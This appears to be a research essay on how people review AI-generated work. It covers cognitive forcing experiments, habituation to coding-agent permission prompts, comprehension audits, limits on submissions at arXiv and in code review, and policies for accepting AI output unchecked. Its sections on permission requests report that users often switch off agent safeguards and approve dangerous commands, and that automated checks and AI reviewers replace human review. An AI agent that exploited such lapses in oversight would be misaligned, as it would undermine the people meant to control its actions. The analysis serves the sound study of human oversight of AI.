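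In the third row, the reviewer has to wait anyway, so checking takes no extra time and becomes the better choice. About 18 of the 100 defective drafts no longer get through, and the firm's average loss per draft falls from 60 minutes to about 50. The delay helps only if the draft is on the screen and the reviewer has nothing else to do. Someone who can answer email during the delay still gives up a minute of email by checking, so the delay gives them no added reason to check.

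A one-minute delay before approval, even if the reviewer can use it to check the draft, has no effect on a reviewer who would have checked for twelve minutes anyway. For reviewers who would otherwise check nothing, the delay saves the firm time only if more than about 0.9% of drafts are defective.

### What a forced step can produce

Reviewers who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can use disagreements to decide what to check. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80% of questions right and the AI gets 90% right, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 72% of questions, and the AI will be right on all of those. It will be wrong on more than a third of the other 28%, so those are worth checking again. Agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

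The reviewer also has to do the whole task first. That may be reasonable for a judgment that takes seconds, but for the analysts' brief it would take 90 minutes, which is all the time the AI could have saved.

A completed test stays useful longer than a written reason or a spoken explanation, because the team can rerun it on every later version. A written reason is quick to provide but easy to fake, since a reviewer can type "looks fine" or have an AI write a paragraph. Explaining a change aloud is harder to fake if the listener knows enough to ask follow-up questions.

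### The first experiment on cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. Doctors were using them before AI advice became common. Some hospitals use checklists, or a "diagnostic time-out" in which the doctor pauses to reconsider. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

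Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

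The table covers the meals on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion for the whole decision | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove. On the whole decision, the fall from 30% to 26% could be due to chance. With either kind of design, people did much worse on these meals than people without AI.

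Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing made people rely less on correct advice. An employer would benefit from forcing only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

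The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the 30-second wait may have worked as well as answering first. This only weakly supports putting a timer on an approve button, because participants waited before seeing the AI's answer and could use the time to study the meal and form their own view. A timer that starts once the AI's answer is on the screen gives people time, but no chance to form a view before seeing the answer.

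Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower with the forcing designs, though people did find those designs more complex.

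People may tolerate friction better at work than in consumer products. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to be more willing to accept friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. This is one researcher's opinion, and professionals with deadlines may also look for ways around the friction.

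Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got 11% of whole decisions right with forcing, up from 2%. The rest improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the unequal benefit is less certain than the paper's summary suggests.

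### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written documents, such as an analysis of product reviews, along with the AI's plan for writing each one. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, and the mistake carried over into the document.

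After a first look at the plan, one group had to name an assumption behind one of its steps. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a "Proceed" button. Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers used to judge who had spotted the mistake.

People who named an assumption accepted the fewest flawed documents, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Doing both exercises had no clear benefit either. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful than naming an assumption,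 which is the opposite of what the results suggest.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, naming assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". Accuracy was also higher on the documents with mistakes, although the unadjusted figures show the reverse. Accidentally counting wrong answers as right ones could explain both findings. If so, naming assumptions would have led to more accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed".

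The questions had no right or wrong answers, and participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions. Someone in a hurry could therefore get past the step by picking an answer without thinking about it.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, the source of the spelling experiment mentioned earlier, used a gentler kind of forcing. It gave people only part of the AI's explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. Full explanations reduced overreliance more, so withholding part seems counterproductive when the whole explanation would let people check the answer.

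Forcing may even make review worse. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to AI in decisions, cites studies finding that forcing can increase automation bias. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

Another approach is to show reviewers useful information before they see the answer. After seeing chatbot users anchor on the answer, Lee and colleagues redesigned their food-science chatbot to show its evidence first. Some of the six people who tried the new version inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The test had no comparison group, so it shows that some people will use such a design but not whether it helps them catch more errors.

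### When people approve almost every request

A reviewer might see a forced question a few times a day, but a coding agent can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times. Claude Code, for example, was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

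A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. The concern is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Once clicking "approve" becomes routine, they may approve a dangerous request as automatically as the safe ones.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

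This is the most direct evidence on habituation to AI permission requests, but the fall from 17% to 5% may have other causes. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. Testers may also have reasonably concluded that danger was rare. Someone who starts out expecting one dangerous request in 20, and gives that expectation about as much weight as 20 actual requests, should expect one in 70 after seeing 50 safe ones. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and real users might be more careful.

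Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even quick prompts can take a lot of time in total. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds. If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, they spend about ten hours answering requests for each one they stop. If they refuse only 5%, they spend about 28 hours.

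Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either turned off permission checks or let the program run shell commands without asking, though these commands can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder, a news site, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Making approval slower or harder can therefore reduce checking if it leads people to turn the requests off.

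People pay more attention to some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permissions. A plan appears less often and includes more detail about what the agent will do, so it may be easier to judge. But people may also reject plans because the plans are wrong more often, or because seeing one changes their mind about what they want.

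### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a much more demanding step, called a comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice to explain it.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. Every important part needs at least one contributor who understands it, but they don't have to explain things that nobody in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, excluding anything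 they learned just before the meeting.

If the contributors fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining individuals, partly because it would give people more reason to cheat.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. But a single failure is little evidence of how common failures are. If four of 17 audits failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%.

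The meetings would be a small part of the work. Suppose two auditors each prepare for two days, hold one 90-minute meeting with three contributors, and spend eight hours between them on the report. Each audit then takes about 48 hours of work, so 17 audits a quarter take about 800 hours, the time of one and a half to two full-time employees. Only about 130 of those hours are meetings. These figures are illustrative and leave out auditor training and any delayed releases.

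People whom nobody audits could spend the largest share of the extra time. If 200 researchers each spent an extra hour a week making sure they understood their AI-assisted work, they would spend 2,600 extra hours a quarter. Those hours would also bring the main benefit, provided they improved the researchers' checking.

There are no data yet on whether comprehension audits would reduce the number of defects that get past review. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits have no real-world track record and that the grading standards need refinement, and they propose a pilot at a leading AI company.

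The main reason to expect some effect is a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify automated advice and showed less automation bias. This does not show that any particular approval procedure will make people feel accountable. An engineer who expects to answer questions about a change may feel more accountable for it than someone who ticks a box marked "I have reviewed this".

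Audits also have an advantage over paying reviewers for correct results, which gives them less reason to check as AI errors become rarer. An audit tests whether people understood the work, even if it contains no errors. If one contribution in 100 is audited and failing sets its author back a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes), it is worth spending up to 24 minutes on each contribution to be sure of passing, however accurate the AI is.

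But a person can understand a change and still miss a defect. The developer who changed the shop's discount function could explain every line of the diff without knowing that the refund page uses the same function. An auditor would find that gap only if they thought to ask what else uses the function.

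## Should the submitter bear more of the cost of checking?

Comprehension audits happen after people have approved the work, but a project can also ask authors to show that they understand and have checked their work before anyone else reviews it. The argument for this is that AI has made submissions much easier to produce, while each one still takes up a reviewer's time.

### What the effort of writing used to do

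Suppose getting a change accepted is worth ten hours of a developer's time, and writing it takes eight. Writing and submitting it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 80%. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, that threshold falls to 5%. If a reviewer spends an hour on each submission, each accepted change takes an average of 1.25 hours of review when the chance of acceptance is 80%, and 20 hours when it is 5%.

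The effort of writing therefore limited the number of submissions without anyone having to set a limit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes how this worked at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. There was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, so the volunteer moderators only had to restrain people who submitted much faster than that.

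Polished work was also a sign of care because it took effort, as Ma pointed out about scientific papers. This sign seems to have weakened in code review too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. When asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% of respondents said descriptions that lacked necessary context had become rarer, and 20% said they had become more common. But 49% said they more often met code authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often.

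### Output has outgrown the people who handle it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

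| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, developers would reduce the ratio of effort to code by only about 2.5%.

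Such a low elasticity limits how much extra code can raise the next stage's output. Suppose 1% more code raises that output by 0.5% when people's effort stays the same. In the model, doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. With an elasticity of one, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and there would be no upper limit.

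The estimate covers all human effort after code is written, including design, coordination and decisions about what to release, so it does not measure review alone. Much of the drop in the table also occurs at stages where review is unlikely to be the cause. The number of lines of code rose far more than the number of files changed, perhaps because AI writes longer code. Developers may also have made more changes to the same projects instead of starting new ones.

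Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet.

Figures from Meta relate more directly to the reviewer's problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. Lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as many lines for colleagues to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

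### What reviewers ask of authors

Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Sixty percent said that overly large changes had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. One interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors".

Respondents to the wider survey said that authors ignored their comments or wasted their time somewhat less often than before, and they reported no clear change in how often they found problems the author should have caught. But the interviewees, who mostly had very heavy review loads, reported more repeated mistakes and less attention to their feedback. Careless submissions may go mainly to the people who review the most, in which case an average over all reviewers would understate the problem.

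In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the survey of 239 practitioners mentioned earlier, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Few rejected AI-written work outright. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the pull request's tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason to put off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description.

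Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen used, and which two of those had helped most. The table shows the remedies that put work on the author. The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how many of the developers who had used a remedy or seen it used put it in their top two.

| Requirement for authors | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two | Share of those familiar with it |
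|---|---|---|---|
| Review your own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Explain the purpose and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Submit only when ready, with a passing build | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Keep the change below a size limit | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Say how you used AI and what you understand | 18% | 10% | 56% |

Self-review and explaining the purpose came first and second among the 14 remedies in the survey. Size limits and statements about AI use ranked much lower, mainly because fewer people had encountered them. The last column is only a rough guide, since someone who had seen just two remedies had little to choose from.

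These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues warn that "reported helpfulness" is not demonstrated effectiveness. Nobody measured whether teams with a self-review rule let fewer defects through. The respondents answered as reviewers, who benefit when authors do more, and their ratings don't account for the extra time authors spend. Only 9% of those invited took part, and people with complaints about review may have been more likely to answer.

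### Self-review, evidence and disclosure

In the ten-hour example used earlier, one draft in ten is defective and the best check takes 12.3 minutes. If the author does this check, 8.5 defective drafts per thousand remain, and under the formula the reviewer should then check nothing. The author now does the checking instead of the reviewer, but the total amount of work is the same. It falls only if the author can find defects faster than the reviewer can.

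Submitters who wrote the code themselves can usually check it more easily than the reviewer, because they know what it is for and which parts were difficult. Submitters who pass on an agent's work may know no more than the reviewer. They may also be under pressure to skip the check. One interviewee described having to merge three pull requests a week. If the reviewer relies on a self-review that never happened, all 100 defective drafts per thousand go out.

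A self-review rule therefore works better if someone can tell whether the author followed it. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks authors to run the team's AI reviewer before submitting a change. The manager then repeats the review, and if it finds problems that the first run should have exposed, the manager can tell that the author skipped it. This takes little of the manager's time, but it tests only whether authors used the tool, not whether they read the code.

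Requiring evidence from the submitter gives the reviewer something to check. A third of the 171 practitioners who proposed a team rule in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted evidence suited to the type of change. For example, a submitter might include a plan for undoing a database change, or screen-reader test results for a change meant to help blind users.

AI can produce evidence as easily as it can produce code, so the presence of evidence shows little. Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can rerun it or compare it with something the author does not control.

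Practitioners judging a newcomer's AI-written change gave most weight to how the person behaves during the review. Of these practitioners, 82.4% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* argues that responding well is hard without understanding the change. That may already be less true. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that code authors simply pass comments on to their agents, which leaves the reviewer coaching an AI through a colleague.

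Disclosing AI use takes submitters very little time, but reviewers can't tell from a disclosure whether anyone checked the work. Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and about half of those policies required disclosure. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said disclosure helps them decide what to look for. One checks every condition for slips in logic when a human wrote the code, and another also asks whether the change should exist at all when AI wrote it. Other interviewees found disclosures useless, or could not say how much AI help makes a change "AI-authored".

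Authors also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since reviewers are less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation. A rule that nobody can enforce therefore puts honest authors at a disadvantage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes a fuller record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which tests they ran and who will maintain the result. Such a record is harder to fake than a checkbox, though an agent could probably write most of it.

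Size limits are easier to enforce because software can measure the length of a change. They directly address one of the most common complaints, but an author can comply by splitting one large change into ten small ones, which leaves reviewers with just as much to read.

### Limiting how much anyone can submit

A cap on submissions gives authors a reason to choose their best work, though it does not require them to check it. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests.

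Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so the first month under the cap shows no sign of a slowdown. One month is weak evidence, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap.

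The total may also be the wrong measure. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Suppose 300 people had each been sending ten papers a month. The cap would remove 2,400 papers, about 6% of September's total, and ordinary growth would hide the drop within a few months. But if each of those papers took a moderator three times as long as a typical one, the cap would save about 15% of the moderators' time. Waiting times and moderators' hours would show whether the cap had this effect.

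Authors can also get around the cap. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. A group of six could submit twelve papers a month, while someone who works alone can submit only two, whether they are careless or exceptionally productive.

闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, points out that a paper counts towards the limit of two papers even if arXiv rejects it. This discourages people from submitting weak papers to see what happens, but an honest author whose paper a moderator wrongly rejects may have to wait until the next month to submit another.

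A limit on the number of submissions under review at one time treats productive authors better. One practitioner in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggested this for AI-written pull requests, and arXiv already limits each author to three active submissions. With a limit of three, an author can make up to 45 submissions a month if each is reviewed in two days, but only about six if each takes two weeks. Authors whose work is quick to review can therefore submit more, and all authors can submit less when reviewers fall behind.

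A limit can also depend on past quality. Meta caps the number of changes that each of its automated coding routines can merge per day without human review, and raises the cap for routines with good safety records, in some cases to 2,000. A similar rule for people would let careful contributors keep submitting a lot of work, but newcomers would have no record to justify a higher limit.

A ban penalizes careless submitters without limiting anyone else. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the policy but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. As with fines for lawyers, the deterrent effect depends on how often someone catches the unchecked work.

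### Newcomers

Requirements for submitters also burden careful people. If a project adds two hours of required preparation to the half-hour change in the first example, submitting makes sense only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. That deters most careless submissions. But a capable newcomer who doesn't know the project's conventions may have the same chance of acceptance as a careless regular, and will also stay away.

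Newcomers may already be finding it harder to get changes accepted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. This may be because maintainers have become more suspicious of strangers or because strangers are sending worse changes. The paper also cites a survey in which about 30% of people whose contributions had been rejected said this had demotivated them or put them off contributing again.

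In the short run, a project loses little code by turning casual contributors away. In one study of popular GitHub projects, they made up 49% of contributors but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. Some future maintainers start out as casual contributors, though, so a project that discourages them may later have fewer people to review its code.

The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* mostly wanted to keep contribution open to newcomers. Before reviewing a newcomer's submission that they suspected was low-effort AI output, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Only 12.6% would close a change because it looked like unmodified AI output. Asking newcomers to show understanding seems fairer than judging them by their history, because they can test and explain a change without having any reputation. By contrast, since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get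 an endorsement from an existing author before submitting, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

Whether the submitter should bear more of the burden of checking also depends on who employs the reviewer. Inside a firm, the same employer pays both people, so moving work from the reviewer to the submitter helps only if the submitter can do it faster or submits poor work less often as a result. The firm can also pay for more review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 16% put management incentives for reviewing among the two most helpful remedies, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours. The case for shifting the burden to the submitter is much stronger in an archive or public software project that depends on volunteers, because it has no such budget and some volunteers will leave if the work becomes unpleasant.

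### Where future checkers come from

All of these remedies depend on having enough people who can check the work. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will reduce their number. In their model, people build expertise by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the experts it will later need to check its AI. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. Experts add to the problem when they turn their knowledge into training data, which helps AI replace them.

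The effect would be slow to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 people who can check its AI's work, four leave each year, and it takes five years of junior work to train a replacement. If the firm halves its junior hiring now, nothing changes for five years, because people already in training fill the gaps. After that, the firm replaces only two of the four who leave each year, so ten years after the cut it has 90 checkers. By the time the shortage is obvious, training more checkers takes another five years.

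The model shows how a shortage of human checkers could arise, but not how likely one is. Its conclusion follows from the assumption that people learn to check by doing routine work. Catalini and colleagues also expect practice in AI simulations to speed up learning, which would make a shortage less likely. The need for human checkers could also fall if AI makes fewer errors or checks its own work reliably.

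The evidence is much thinner than the theory. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. Even if AI caused all of that fall, the loss of junior jobs does not show whether there will be too few experts later, or whether juniors who still have jobs learn less when they work with AI.

Newman and colleagues' survey comes a little closer to measuring learning. Of the respondents who compared review with earlier practice, 62% agreed that talking to authors felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. These respondents were divided on whether it had become less useful for understanding their own company's code. Only 8% of all respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived,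 so the survey mostly records how experienced developers see the change. Testing the theory would require following junior developers for several years and measuring how many planted errors they can find.

If Catalini and colleagues are right, self-review has a benefit that the ratings do not measure, because juniors who must check and explain their own AI-written changes get practice at finding errors. Having an AI reviewer do the check would save time now, but the juniors would lose that practice.

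## When can output be accepted without a human check?

If people who can check AI output are scarce, a firm has to choose what they check. They can check everything, a random sample, or only what looks risky. Another AI can also check the output first and send them only what it flags.

### Four policies for 1,000 drafts

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts. As before, a missed defect wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes ten. Each human check takes ten minutes, and reviewers find 86% of the defects in the drafts they check.

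The risk policy uses a score that flags 10% of the drafts, and those contain 60% of the defects. Adams and colleagues give these figures as an example for Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a code change will cause an incident. In the last policy, an AI reviewer flags 53% of defective drafts and 6% of sound ones, and people check whatever it flags. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured roughly these rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

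The table shows total hours lost to checking, repairs and missed defects, at four error rates.

| Policy | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | **10** |
| Check everything | **316** | 197 | 174 | 168 |
| Check a random tenth | 932 | 200 | 62 | 26 |
| Check the riskiest tenth | 507 | **115** | 41 | 22 |
| Let an AI check first | 567 | 121 | **38** | 16 |

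Accepting every draft unchecked takes the fewest total hours when less than 0.23% of drafts are defective. Between 0.23% and 1%, the best policy is to let the AI check first, and between 1% and 4.4% it is to check the riskiest tenth. Above about 4.4%, it is to check everything. Adjusting the length of each check would save some time (at 2%, a shorter check of every draft brings the total down to 158 hours), but the best policy in each column stays the same.

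Some checking is worthwhile even when the overall error rate is below the break-even rate q†, which was 0.85% in this example, because q† applies to drafts the reviewer has no specific information about. At an overall error rate of 0.5%, about 4% of the drafts that the AI reviewer flags are defective, so those are still worth checking.

Checking a random sample is never the cheapest policy, because its total cost always lies between those of checking everything and checking nothing. But it is how a firm finds out the error rate, which it needs to know to use the other policies.

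### How many clean audits justify skipping review

Suppose a firm audits k randomly chosen drafts thoroughly and finds no defects. If the true error rate is q and errors are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)^k. To support skipping review, the result should be unlikely for a model at the break-even rate. Setting the chance to 5% at q = q† gives

k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − q†) is close to q† when q† is small. At 0.85%, Lijo calculates that the firm needs 352 audits, all of them clean. The 95% confidence means that a model at or above the break-even rate would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

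The test is also hard for good models to pass. A model with half the break-even error rate has a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. If the audits find one defect, the firm needs to audit about 560 drafts in total to support the same conclusion. If auditors miss 14% of defects, as the ten-minute check does, the firm needs to audit 408 drafts without finding a defect.

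The number of audits needed grows with the stakes. If a missed defect wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, q† falls to about 0.008% and the firm needs roughly 36,000 clean audits. Few firms could justify skipping review of such work by this method.

Lijo's own experiment included a case where review was unnecessary. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 financial briefs, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure and corrected nothing, because the drafts had no errors. Sonnet also made no errors when it wrote the briefs alone, and having Haiku draft and Sonnet check cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

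That alone doesn't show the review was a mistake, since nobody knew beforehand that the drafts were clean. But Haiku made no errors in 140 briefs across the experiment, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Even at 2.1%, a perfect check would save an average of 12.6 minutes per brief, while looking up all nine figures was counted as taking 27 minutes.

### When a clean record stops applying

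A clean record is evidence about one model doing one kind of work. A new model has a new error rate, and an old model's error rate may change with a new prompt, new source documents or a new kind of task. In the earlier example, no number of clean audits of routine briefs would reveal the 19% error rate on unusual ones.

The formula also fails if errors come in groups. Suppose 350 drafts come from 35 templates, ten drafts each, and a flawed template spoils all ten. The firm has then in effect tested only 35 independent items, and finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 8%. Lijo's 140 briefs have this weakness too, since they came from only 20 sets of filings.

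A firm can watch for such changes by continuing to audit a small sample of drafts after it stops routine review. If the error rate jumps to 5%, a thorough audit of 100 random drafts has a 99% chance of finding at least one defect. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would be much harder to spot, because the same audit would find no defects about 60% of the time.

### Predicting which changes need attention

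Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict which pull requests (PRs) would take the most reviewing. They used 33,707 PRs written by AI agents and defined high-effort PRs as the 20% with the most reviews and comments. Their model used only information available when the agent opened the PR, such as its size, the file types it changed and whether its description included a plan.

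The model ranked a high-effort pull request (PR) above one that was not high-effort about 96% of the time. This fell to 83% on projects outside its training data. If maintainers looked only at the 20% of PRs with the highest predicted effort, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones. Most of the predictive power came from the PR's size, and a model that used only the PR's description did little better than chance.

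This could help a team plan its time, but review effort is a poor measure of risk. A long change may attract many comments about naming and contain no defect. The sales-tax fix described earlier changed only twelve lines, so a size-based model would probably have given it low priority, even though it removed tax for customers abroad. Dao and colleagues found a similar problem with small PRs that looked safe but stalled because the agent could not deal with feedback.

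Meta's score predicts incidents, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. It is one part of RADAR, which can approve and merge code changes without a person. An AI reviewer must also be confident that a change is safe, and an automated coding routine must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

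Those comparisons reveal little about how well RADAR reviews changes, because Meta gives it the safer ones. If the riskiest tenth of changes causes 60% of incidents, a change in that tenth is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a change in the rest, even before review. A fairer test would randomly assign equally risky changes to RADAR or to human reviewers.

The savings disappear if the risk score in the table is no better than chance. At a 2% error rate, checking the riskiest tenth would then take 200 hours instead of 115, the same as accepting everything, and about 18 defects would escape instead of ten. The firm might not notice, since nobody looks at unflagged drafts. Auditing some of them would reveal the problem slowly, because in 200 audits the firm would find about two defects if the score works and four if it doesn't.

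### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 public pull requests. Among those whose reviews contained comments but no formal decision, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should not replace human ones.

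Merge rate does not measure accuracy, though, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in a PR lowers the rate. A human comment also shows that someone on the project took an interest, and nobody may have wanted a PR that received only automatic comments. About 20% of the AI-only PRs were still open, twice the share for human-only ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noisy comments. In 60% of the abandoned AI-only PRs, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But they did not analyse comments on the merged PRs, which may have been just as noisy.

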